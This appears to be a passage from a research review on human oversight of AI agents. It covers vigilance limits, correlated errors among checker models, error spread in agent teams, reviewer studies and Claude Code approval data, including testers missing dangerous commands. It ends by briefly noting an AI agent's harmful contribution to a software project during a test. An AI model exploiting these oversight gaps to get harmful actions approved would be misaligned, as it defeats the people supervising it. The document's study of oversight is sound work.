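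Bainbridge also cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay alert for more than about half an hour while watching a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reading one purchase proposal at a desk is a different task, and Bainbridge says that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. The vigilance argument therefore applies most directly to a manager approving hundreds of nearly identical orders.

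Governments nevertheless often require human oversight of the algorithms they use. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green concluded that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies create a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will sign off on each result, and that person may then be blamed. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports a similar comment by Green about Gmail's spam protection, whose human overseers have many cases to review and little time.

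Agents based on language models can create a problem by making most of the choices that lead to an answer before the reviewer sees it. Davidovic considers agents that combine battlefield data from drones, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports. A commander might tell such an agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and ask it to find the right one. The agent decides which sensors to use and which conflicting reports to trust. If three cameras show a patch of blue that could be the hostage's clothing, the agent decides whether this is enough evidence. Its memory of an earlier ambush could also change how it interprets a new radar signal.

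Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who gets an incomplete file. A police officer reports that the suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the wrongful charge results mainly from the officer's choice of evidence. Davidovic argues that human judgement counts only if it helps to explain the outcome, so a person's final sign-off is "little more than window-dressing" if an agent chose and interpreted the evidence.

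The comparison is weaker when the reviewer can get information from elsewhere. A supply-chain manager can call a supplier, but an officer under fire has no time to recheck hundreds of sensors. Davidovic is writing about lethal military uses and accepts that people may keep real control over some other agents. The argument is also partly about future systems. Davidovic uses Anduril's Lattice, a battle-management platform, as a model for them but finds no public evidence that it runs on language-model agents. The US Department of Defense has said it plans to develop agents for battle management.

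Sceptics would rely on several other safeguards.

- **Narrow permissions.** An ordering agent could have access only to approved suppliers and a fixed daily budget. Davidovic recommends that some of an agent's controls work without a language model to interpret them.
- **Automatic checks.** Bainbridge discusses hardware locks and computer checks that counter human error. In most cases it is better to check the effect of an action, because the check then works whatever method the operator used. In purchasing, software could reject any order that would leave the warehouse with more than three months' stock.
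- **Reversible actions.** A contract with free cancellation for 24 hours would give the company time to correct a bad purchase. If a plant is simple and cheap to stop, Bainbridge would have it shut down automatically. Some failures develop within seconds and need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the plant.
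- **Monitoring.** Bainbridge would use automatic alarms to detect rare faults, with further alarms if necessary to check the first ones. Automatic systems should also fail in an obvious way, because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is out of control.

Davidovic also calls for new ways to test agents before use, including deliberate attempts to make them fail and trials in which they work with people. Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review the case before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Companies are having a similar debate about security. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that a human in the loop isn't always the recommended safeguard, as businesses prepare to deploy thousands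 of agents.

A strong objection to the sceptics is that automatic safeguards work best against failures that someone has foreseen. In Mitchell and colleagues' nuclear example, people discovered that the automatic warning was wrong. Bainbridge acknowledges that written procedures cannot cover every possibility and that operators are expected to fill the gaps. A company that removed its manager from the purchasing process might have nobody to notice a problem that its rules didn't cover.

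The sceptics reply that they don't want to remove people everywhere. Green would keep human oversight where evidence shows that it works. Davidovic would limit how far a person's judgement can be from the outcome, depending on whether the purpose is safety, responsibility, dignity or stable institutions. The nuclear example fits this reply fairly well, because the people involved could compare separate warning systems. If an agent had combined the warnings into a single assessment, they might have had nothing to compare it with.

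Monitoring is still a problem for the sceptics. Davidovic argues that people cannot follow an agent's many choices in real time, so another AI tool would have to monitor them. A person supervising that tool would be judging whether it worked properly rather than whether the target was the right one. Davidovic leaves open whether this would be good enough.

### Four questions that divide the views

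Part of this disagreement is moral, since no experiment can show whether a machine should ever have the authority to order a strike. But supporters of the three views also expect different answers to four questions that evidence could help settle.

1. **Do agents that check each other's work make fewer errors?** Researchers could give the same cases to a single agent and to a team with built-in checks, and count the wrong recommendations from each. Selective review needs these checks to work because nobody looks at most routine cases. Sceptics need them too if they want AI tools to monitor agents. Both would have a problem if the team often made *common-cause errors*, mistakes that several agents make together because they share a model, a source or an assumption.

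2. **Do reviewers catch the errors that remain?** Researchers could put known errors into evidence packages and count how many the reviewers find, and how many good proposals they wrongly reject. The test should cover light and heavy workloads, and reviewers with and without access to the original sources. A high detection rate under heavy workloads would support mandatory approval. If reviewers did well only with a few cases, that would favour selective review, and poor results throughout would support the sceptics.

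3. **Can people make a considered decision before the delay causes harm?** A dispatch centre or a purchasing department could record how long each review takes and compare it with the time available. Busy days matter most, because a reviewer who needs ten minutes for one request may need two hours to get through a queue. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that tests of one system with many approvals, Magentic-UI, don't show whether such supervision stays effective over long periods or with many tasks.

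4. **When an approved action causes harm, could the person who approved it have prevented it?** Investigators could check whether the reviewer had the necessary information, enough time and the power to refuse. If the answer is usually yes, this would support Zou and colleagues' claim that human involvement makes accountability clearer. If it is usually no, this would support Green's concern that the blame falls on front-line staff for failures they could not control.

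## Whether agents that check each other reduce errors

Several agents may check a purchase proposal before it reaches the supply-chain manager. If they catch nearly every mistake, the manager can concentrate on whether the purchase is worth the money. Otherwise, the manager may be relying on facts that nobody has properly verified.

Some checks compare a claim with something outside the language model. Software can look up a part number or recalculate how many days the stock will last, and the supply-chain system described earlier traces suppliers in a database. These checks can still fail, for example if a stock record is out of date, but a persuasive argument from the drafting agent doesn't affect them. Other checks use a second language model to review the first one's answer. The second model can assess questions that can't be settled by looking in a database, such as whether a supplier's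 email amounts to a firm promise. But it may have learned from much the same text as the first model and often reads the same documents, so it may accept a mistake for the same reason that the first model made it.

### Three checkers and a shared mistake

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 errors in a year, and three checkers each miss 10% of them. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the same error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so on average one error a year reaches the manager.

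Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 errors fool all three checkers, perhaps because they all read a port authority's notice that gave the wrong reopening date. Each checker still misses 100 errors in total, so it misses 50 of the other 950, or about 5.3%. The chance that all three miss any given one of those 950 is about 0.00015 (0.053 × 0.053 × 0.053). But the 50 shared errors all get through, so the manager receives about 5% of the errors instead of 0.1%.

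Those 50 are common-cause errors. The company wouldn't find them by testing the checkers one at a time, because each would still catch 90% of the errors. A fourth checker that read the same notice would miss the same 50.

For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that both accept the same false claim:

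p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. ρ is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the checkers accept exactly the same false claims. In the example, the correlation between any two of the three checkers is about 0.47, close to what researchers have measured in real models.

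### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one.

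The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes by dividing the number of models by 1 + (number of models − 1) × correlation. For nine models, that gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

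These items were harder than most facts in a purchase proposal, and people often disagreed about them. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 votes.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested a newer and much larger group of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. Estimating the rate from how often pairs of models failed together gives about 2%, so a company that tests its checkers in pairs could underestimate how often they all fail together.

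Chen counted the problems that every model got wrong. These made up 5.2% of the total, so no majority vote among the models could have scored above 94.8%. Checking might help a little more, because the models gave different wrong answers on some of these problems, and that disagreement would at least warn a reviewer.

Models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it gave weaker models too much credit because it marked an answer as correct if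 it had made the same mistake.

### How errors spread through a team

In those studies, each model answered separately. Agents in a team also build on each other's work, which can correct an error or spread it.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. The single agents and the teams had the same tools and overall computing budget. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator checked the agents' work. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with each other. Hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents.

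| Layout | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | "Error amplification" in the run logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figures in the last column are easy to misread. They estimate how much extra work the agents did because of failed coordination. An amplification of 17.2 can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because the single agent already failed more than half of them. The third column, calculated from the completion rates, shows much smaller differences. (The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio, slightly higher than its average completion rates imply.)

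The study contains some evidence that checking helps. Factual errors fell by 22.7% on average in the three layouts where an orchestrator or other agents examined the work, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where the agents could compare numbers. Errors rose by 4.6% in the independent layout. But more than three quarters of the errors remained on average even with checking, and the teams completed about as many tasks overall as a single agent. One likely reason is that they used part of their fixed budget on messages to each other.

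The averages also cover tasks with very different results. With an orchestrator, the agents scored 63.1% on financial analysis, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, they scored 28.2%, while a single agent scored 56.8%. Responding to a port closure involves both kinds of task. Agents can look into suppliers, stock and shipping separately, but they can't work out how many controllers to buy until they know how long the closure will last.

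A reviewer agent won't necessarily stop an error. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested six frameworks for building agent teams by planting a false statement in the first agent's instructions and counting how many agents adopted it. In five of the six, every agent did, including those in some teams with reviewers or quality checkers. This was a severe test, since agents are supposed to follow their instructions. An ordinary mistake on a web page might spread less easily.

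A checker's position also affects whether it catches errors. In the model that *From Spark to Fire* uses, an agent is more likely to adopt a claim if several others repeat it. Suppose the news agent misreads the reopening date, and the stock and drafting agents both use that date. A checker at the end sees the date three times, which looks like confirmation even though all three mentions come from one mistake. Checking the date right after the news agent reads it would work better. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) gives a way to estimate such effects for a whole system, based on how each agent responds to wrong input, where the error starts and which agent produces the final output.

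### Dividing a task without independent checks

*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) reports one of the most striking results in favour of agent teams. In the test scenario, a login service starts to fail after a software update. The correct response is to return to the previous version, 2.3.0, and check the database connections.

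Drammeh ran 348 trials, 116 for each of three methods. The first only simulated a person reading dashboards and produced no recommendations, so the useful comparison is between the other two. In one, a single prompt asked a language model for the cause, the remedy and the risks. In the other, the first prompt asked for the cause, a second used that answer to plan a remedy, and a third assessed the risks of the plan. Drammeh rated 2 of 115 recommendations from the single prompt as "actionable", compared with all 116 from the three prompts. (One single-prompt trial took more than an hour, and the comparison leaves it out.)

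A program calculated the ratings. Feasible actions earned up to 0.4 points, specific details such as version numbers up to 0.3, and words shared with the correct answer up to 0.3. A recommendation needed more than 0.5 to count as actionable. Both methods always earned the full 0.4 for feasibility, so the difference between them came entirely from specific details and shared words. No engineer judged whether the recommendations would have worked.

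All three "agents" were calls to TinyLlama, a very small model by current standards, with about 1.1 billion parameters. The trials suggest that a weak model gives more specific answers when it handles one part of a task at a time. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the prompts also differed in other ways. The planning prompt asked for version numbers, which counted toward the score, while the single prompt asked only for specific commands. The risk prompt named 2.3.0 as the last stable version, but the published single prompt doesn't mention it.

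Drammeh's trials can't show whether agents catch each other's mistakes. If the first call had blamed the wrong cause, the second would have received it as fact. The third call assessed the plan's risks, but Drammeh didn't measure whether it found errors, and no step sent a bad plan back for correction. To test this, a researcher could plant a wrong diagnosis and see whether the risk assessor flags it, first with the same model in every role and then with a different model as the assessor.

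The three-prompt method also scored 0.692 in all 116 trials. Drammeh presents this as the kind of consistency that a company could promise its customers. But every trial used the same incident, so the result may not hold for others. The identical scores are also surprising, because the model's settings allowed its wording to vary. Drammeh attributes them to dividing the task but doesn't test that explanation.

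### When agents with different roles confer

Designers may hope that agents with different roles will consider a problem from different perspectives. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested this idea with three agents that played the intake staff, the care provider and the scheduler of an outpatient clinic. Each agent rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime on a scale from 1 to 9. All three used the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B.

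At first, the agents' priorities matched their roles. For example, the intake agent gave more weight to waiting time than the others did, and the provider agent gave more weight to overtime. Boresta and colleagues tested each agent under four sets of clinic conditions and found the expected difference in all 12 cases. The agents then saw each other's ratings and revised their own over three rounds. In one version they exchanged only numbers, and in another they also exchanged arguments.

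| Method | Role difference remained | Unclear | Role difference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchange of numbers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Exchange of arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Averaging by formula | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The formula moved every rating towards the group average by the same proportion, so it always kept the agents in the same order. Discussion could also bring the agents closer together, but when the clinic expected a lot of overtime, it left their priorities further apart than before. The agents still disagreed, but their disagreement no longer reflected their different roles, which were the reason for having three agents.

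Discussion also made the agents less responsive to the facts. When patients' waiting time went up, the agents raised its importance by an average of 0.59 points before discussion. After discussion, the increase was 0.29 points when the agents exchanged only numbers and 0.19 when they exchanged arguments.

In a second experiment, agents chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department. One plan in each pair had shorter waits, and the other needed fewer opening hours at a minor injuries unit. Boresta and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. Agents using a 9-billion-parameter model chose the same plan both times in only 19% to 26% of pairs, depending on their role. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the range was 29% to 61%. The agents usually chose the plan shown first.

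These are small models, and larger ones may be more consistent. The study also didn't compare the agents' priorities with those of real patients or staff. But it gives designers an easy test. If an agent prefers supplier A to supplier B, the system can ask again with B listed first. If the answer changes, the system should report in the evidence package that the agent has no stable preference.

### What a summary can leave out

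The manager usually sees a summary of the agents' work, which can hide their disagreement even if they never discuss the case. Suppose three agents estimate the chance that the port will stay closed for more than five days. Two put it at 90% and 85%, and the third puts it at 30% because it has found a notice from the harbour pilots. The orchestrator averages the estimates to 68%, and the drafting agent writes that the closure will "probably last more than five days". The manager would read the same sentence if all three estimates had been 68%. The summary also leaves out the pilots' notice, which might have settled the matter.

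Two of the main ways agent teams fail, according to Reid and colleagues, are that agents lose information when they pass messages to each other and that they reinforce each other's errors until they reach a false consensus. In experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, agents working alone left out relevant context in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and an orchestrator reduced this to 8.3%. That measure covers only facts the agents needed for the task, so it doesn't show whether one agent's objection reached the final answer.

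In Kohli's results, the majority answer was wrong 36.9% of the time when at least one of the nine models disagreed, compared with 9.1% when all nine gave the same answer. A reviewer who sees only the majority's answer therefore misses a useful warning that it is more likely to be wrong when the vote was split.

But a company can't simply send every split vote to a person, because that could mean reviewing most of the cases. At least one model disagreed on 681 of Kohli's 1,000 items. A person reviewing all of these would see about 250 of the panel's 280 wrong answers, but not the other 29, which were unanimous.

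### Remedies that researchers have tested

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families with *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

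The formula shows why the gain is so small. If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, cuts it to 2.0%. A company should therefore give a checker's accuracy priority over who made it. Chen found that a group of different models did better than repeated answers from one model when the models were equally good. But when Kim, Gu and colleagues mixed models under an orchestrator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model.

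Kohli tried to improve how a panel of models' answers are combined by giving more weight to accurate models and by estimating each model's error rate from the votes. The dependable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

**Contradiction checks.** Gorbett and colleagues also asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so software can detect the error without knowing the answer. In the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. It misses a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. For example, a checker that relies on a wrong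 reopening date would pass, because it would accept "the port reopens on Thursday" and reject "the port stays closed on Thursday".

All of these comparisons gave every model the same questions and facts, so they couldn't test whether separate sources help. In principle, separate sources are the most direct remedy for the wrong port notice. One agent could read the notice while another checked ship-tracking data or telephoned the terminal. The sources must be independent, though, because three news sites that copied the port authority's notice would repeat its mistake.

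To show disagreement, a system could save each agent's estimate and reasons before any discussion, and put the strongest objection next to the recommendation in the evidence package. Kohli's results suggest that this information would be useful, and Boresta and colleagues' results suggest collecting it early. Neither study gave it to a human reviewer, so the studies don't show whether it would improve the final decision.

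### How to settle the question

A convincing experiment would test several arrangements on the same cases with known errors: a single agent with the full computing budget, the same agent with database and calculation checks, and teams whose checkers use the same model, a different model or a different source. The researchers would record which errors each checker missed, since only that shows how many errors all of them missed. They would also count the good proposals that checkers rejected, because a checker that rejects everything catches every error. For a chain of agents, *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) offers a measure that is below 1 if the chain reduces factual errors and above 1 if it adds to them.

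The test would need many errors. If none of 300 planted errors gets past all the checkers, the researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate of joint misses is below about 1%. To support the 0.1% in the first calculation, they would need about 3,000 planted errors with no joint misses. Few companies have records of that many mistakes in port closures, so most of the test errors would be invented. The people who invent them may overlook the same things as the checkers, so the test should also include real mistakes from past disruptions, even if there are only a few dozen.

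## Whether reviewers catch the errors that reach them

The agents' checks will miss some errors, including those that several agents share, and the reviewer has the last chance to stop them. Most of the debate about approval gates concerns reviewers who approve bad recommendations, but reviewers can also reject good ones, as emergency dispatchers did in a large Danish trial.

### Alerts that dispatchers could ignore

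Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service from September 2018 to December 2019. Software analysed emergency calls and estimated, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a threshold, the trial randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but those who accepted it were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once.

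The trial randomly assigned 5,242 calls. After the researchers removed false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started resuscitation, 654 confirmed cardiac arrests remained. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and the data fit anything from a fall in recognition of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups.

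Yet the software detected 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. Part of the explanation is the design of the trial, which included only arrests that the software had detected. Dispatchers without an alert already recognised 90.5% of these, so even following every alert could have added only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect.

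The software also raised between four and five false alarms for every real arrest, so a dispatcher who had seen several in a row had some reason to trust the caller's account over an alert. But dispatchers in the alert group never recognised 22 cardiac arrests that the software had flagged. In hindsight, Blomberg and colleagues think they should have trained the dispatchers more.

If dispatchers in both groups had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free, and is a question more for the service's managers than for a dispatcher in the middle of a call.

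The Copenhagen software is older than today's language models, and few trials have followed. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. Only two were randomised trials, and they showed no consistent improvement.

A more recent trial had a slightly better result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 situations at two Swedish centres in which several lower-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient, as measured later by vital signs, in 68.3% of cases when software marked the patient it rated at highest risk, and in 62.5% when it didn't. The result is only just statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues warn that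 rerunning their method for filling in missing data can change whether it is significant.

The Swedish dispatchers followed the software in 80.9% of cases. If they had always followed it, an estimated 72.2% of choices would have been correct, so their overrides seem to have made the results a little worse on average. But vital signs don't capture everything that makes a patient urgent, and some overrides may have had good reasons that the measure missed.

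### Whether people and AI do better together

The Swedish result fits a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

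The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The losses came mainly in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they do when they approve or reject a purchase.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same set-up for different tasks:

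| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI gets it wrong. If so, a supply-chain manager should help most with questions such as which customers will tolerate a delay, and may do harm by overruling the agents' stock calculations.

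Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which drew on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the two together again did worse than the better of them alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

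These averages don't show whether an approval gate is worthwhile, because they usually count all mistakes equally, while a company builds a gate mainly to stop the expensive ones. A reviewer who introduces three inexpensive mistakes and prevents one very expensive one lowers the average score but may still save the company money.

### Wrong advice with good references

How people respond to wrong recommendations matters most at a gate. In an older, much-cited experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, some of them deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

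Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For some of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors took part, about 70% of them consulted the model, and those given the flawed advice scored significantly lower. Their training evidently didn't protect them from automation bias.

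*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of supporting evidence. In the study, 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. When the physician thought no source supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and some physicians may have rated a source as supportive because the AI had already persuaded them. Still, the result suggests that an agent that recommends the wrong controller and attaches a real data sheet may be more dangerous than one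 that attaches no evidence.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. All four tested experts on work like their own, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. They identified most such statements when they oversaw its work, and made fewer errors overall with the system. A purchasing manager who has bought controllers for ten years is better placed to catch an AI system's errors than an online worker predicting whether a stranger will reoffend.

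### Checking an agent's finished work

An agent hands over completed work, which can be harder to judge than a single answer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

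Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company can't rely on reviewers' confidence to identify missed defects. The time they spent was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. Knowledge of the work also seems to matter more than familiarity with the tool. Beginners at programming fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

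Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that uses a web browser. Their first study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. During a pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it although the browser showed only two.

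The researchers then designed a new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants judged whether finished answers were correct. They were slightly faster with the new display, and were right in 37 of 48 judgments, compared with 35 of 48 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green tick beside each requirement made people too sure, since it also appeared when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met the requirement.

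All of these people knew they were in a study, and most had little to lose. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research in general for relying heavily on artificial checking tasks. Records from real use avoid that problem but have others.

### What approval rates show

The best field data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Critics of mandatory approval expect users to become inattentive, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

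Many users have also reduced the number of requests they see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

A reviewer who approves 97% of requests could be careful or careless. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe and routine, and if 97 of every 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve exactly 97%. Someone who rejects 3% of requests at random will have the same approval rate but will catch only 3% of the harmful ones. To tell these two reviewers apart, a company has to know which requests were harmful.

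When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan is easier to form an opinion about than a shell command, and a user may reject one only because they would prefer a different approach. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have replaced approval of each step with looser supervision.

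Anthropic also measured attention more directly in an experiment. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

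The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only 6 of them. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's. A person who reviews what an automatic check has passed may therefore catch an even smaller share of errors than tests of that person alone suggest.

The testers may have done worse than users would in their own projects, because they were there to finish a coding task in a test environment where a destructive command could do them no harm. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making automatic checks the default. The company's comparison of real sessions supports the test result but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.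 Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### When an imperfect reviewer is worth having

Suppose agents send a manager 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. If the manager catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 3% of the 980 sound ones, the review stops 10 errors and blocks about 29 sound recommendations, so roughly three out of four rejections are mistakes.

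Leaving aside the time that review takes, the gate saves money if the 10 errors it catches would have cost more than its 29 wrong rejections, which means a missed error must cost more than about 2.9 times as much as a wrong rejection. If a wrong rejection costs €200 in delay, a missed error must cost more than €588. If each review also takes €5 of the manager's time, the reviews cost €5,000 in total and the threshold rises to €1,088.

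The manager in this example approves 96.1% of the recommendations. A perfect reviewer would approve 98%, so a better reviewer can have a higher approval rate.

The threshold depends heavily on how good the agents and the reviewer are. In each row below, the reviewer rejects 3% of sound recommendations. The third row uses the detection rate from Anthropic's experiment.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share caught | Errors stopped | Good actions blocked | A missed error must cost at least |
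|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 29 | 2.9 × a wrong rejection |
| 20 | 90% | 18 | 29 | 1.6 × |
| 20 | 13.6% | 2.7 | 29 | 10.8 × |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 30 | 11.9 × |

The last row shows that as agents improve and make fewer errors, the same reviewer does more harm than good unless the remaining errors are very damaging. This favours selective review for routine orders. For rare actions with severe consequences, even a weak reviewer can easily be worth having, and people do sometimes stop such actions. In July 2026, a human maintainer stopped a harmful contribution that an AI agent made to a software project during a UK AI Security Institute test.

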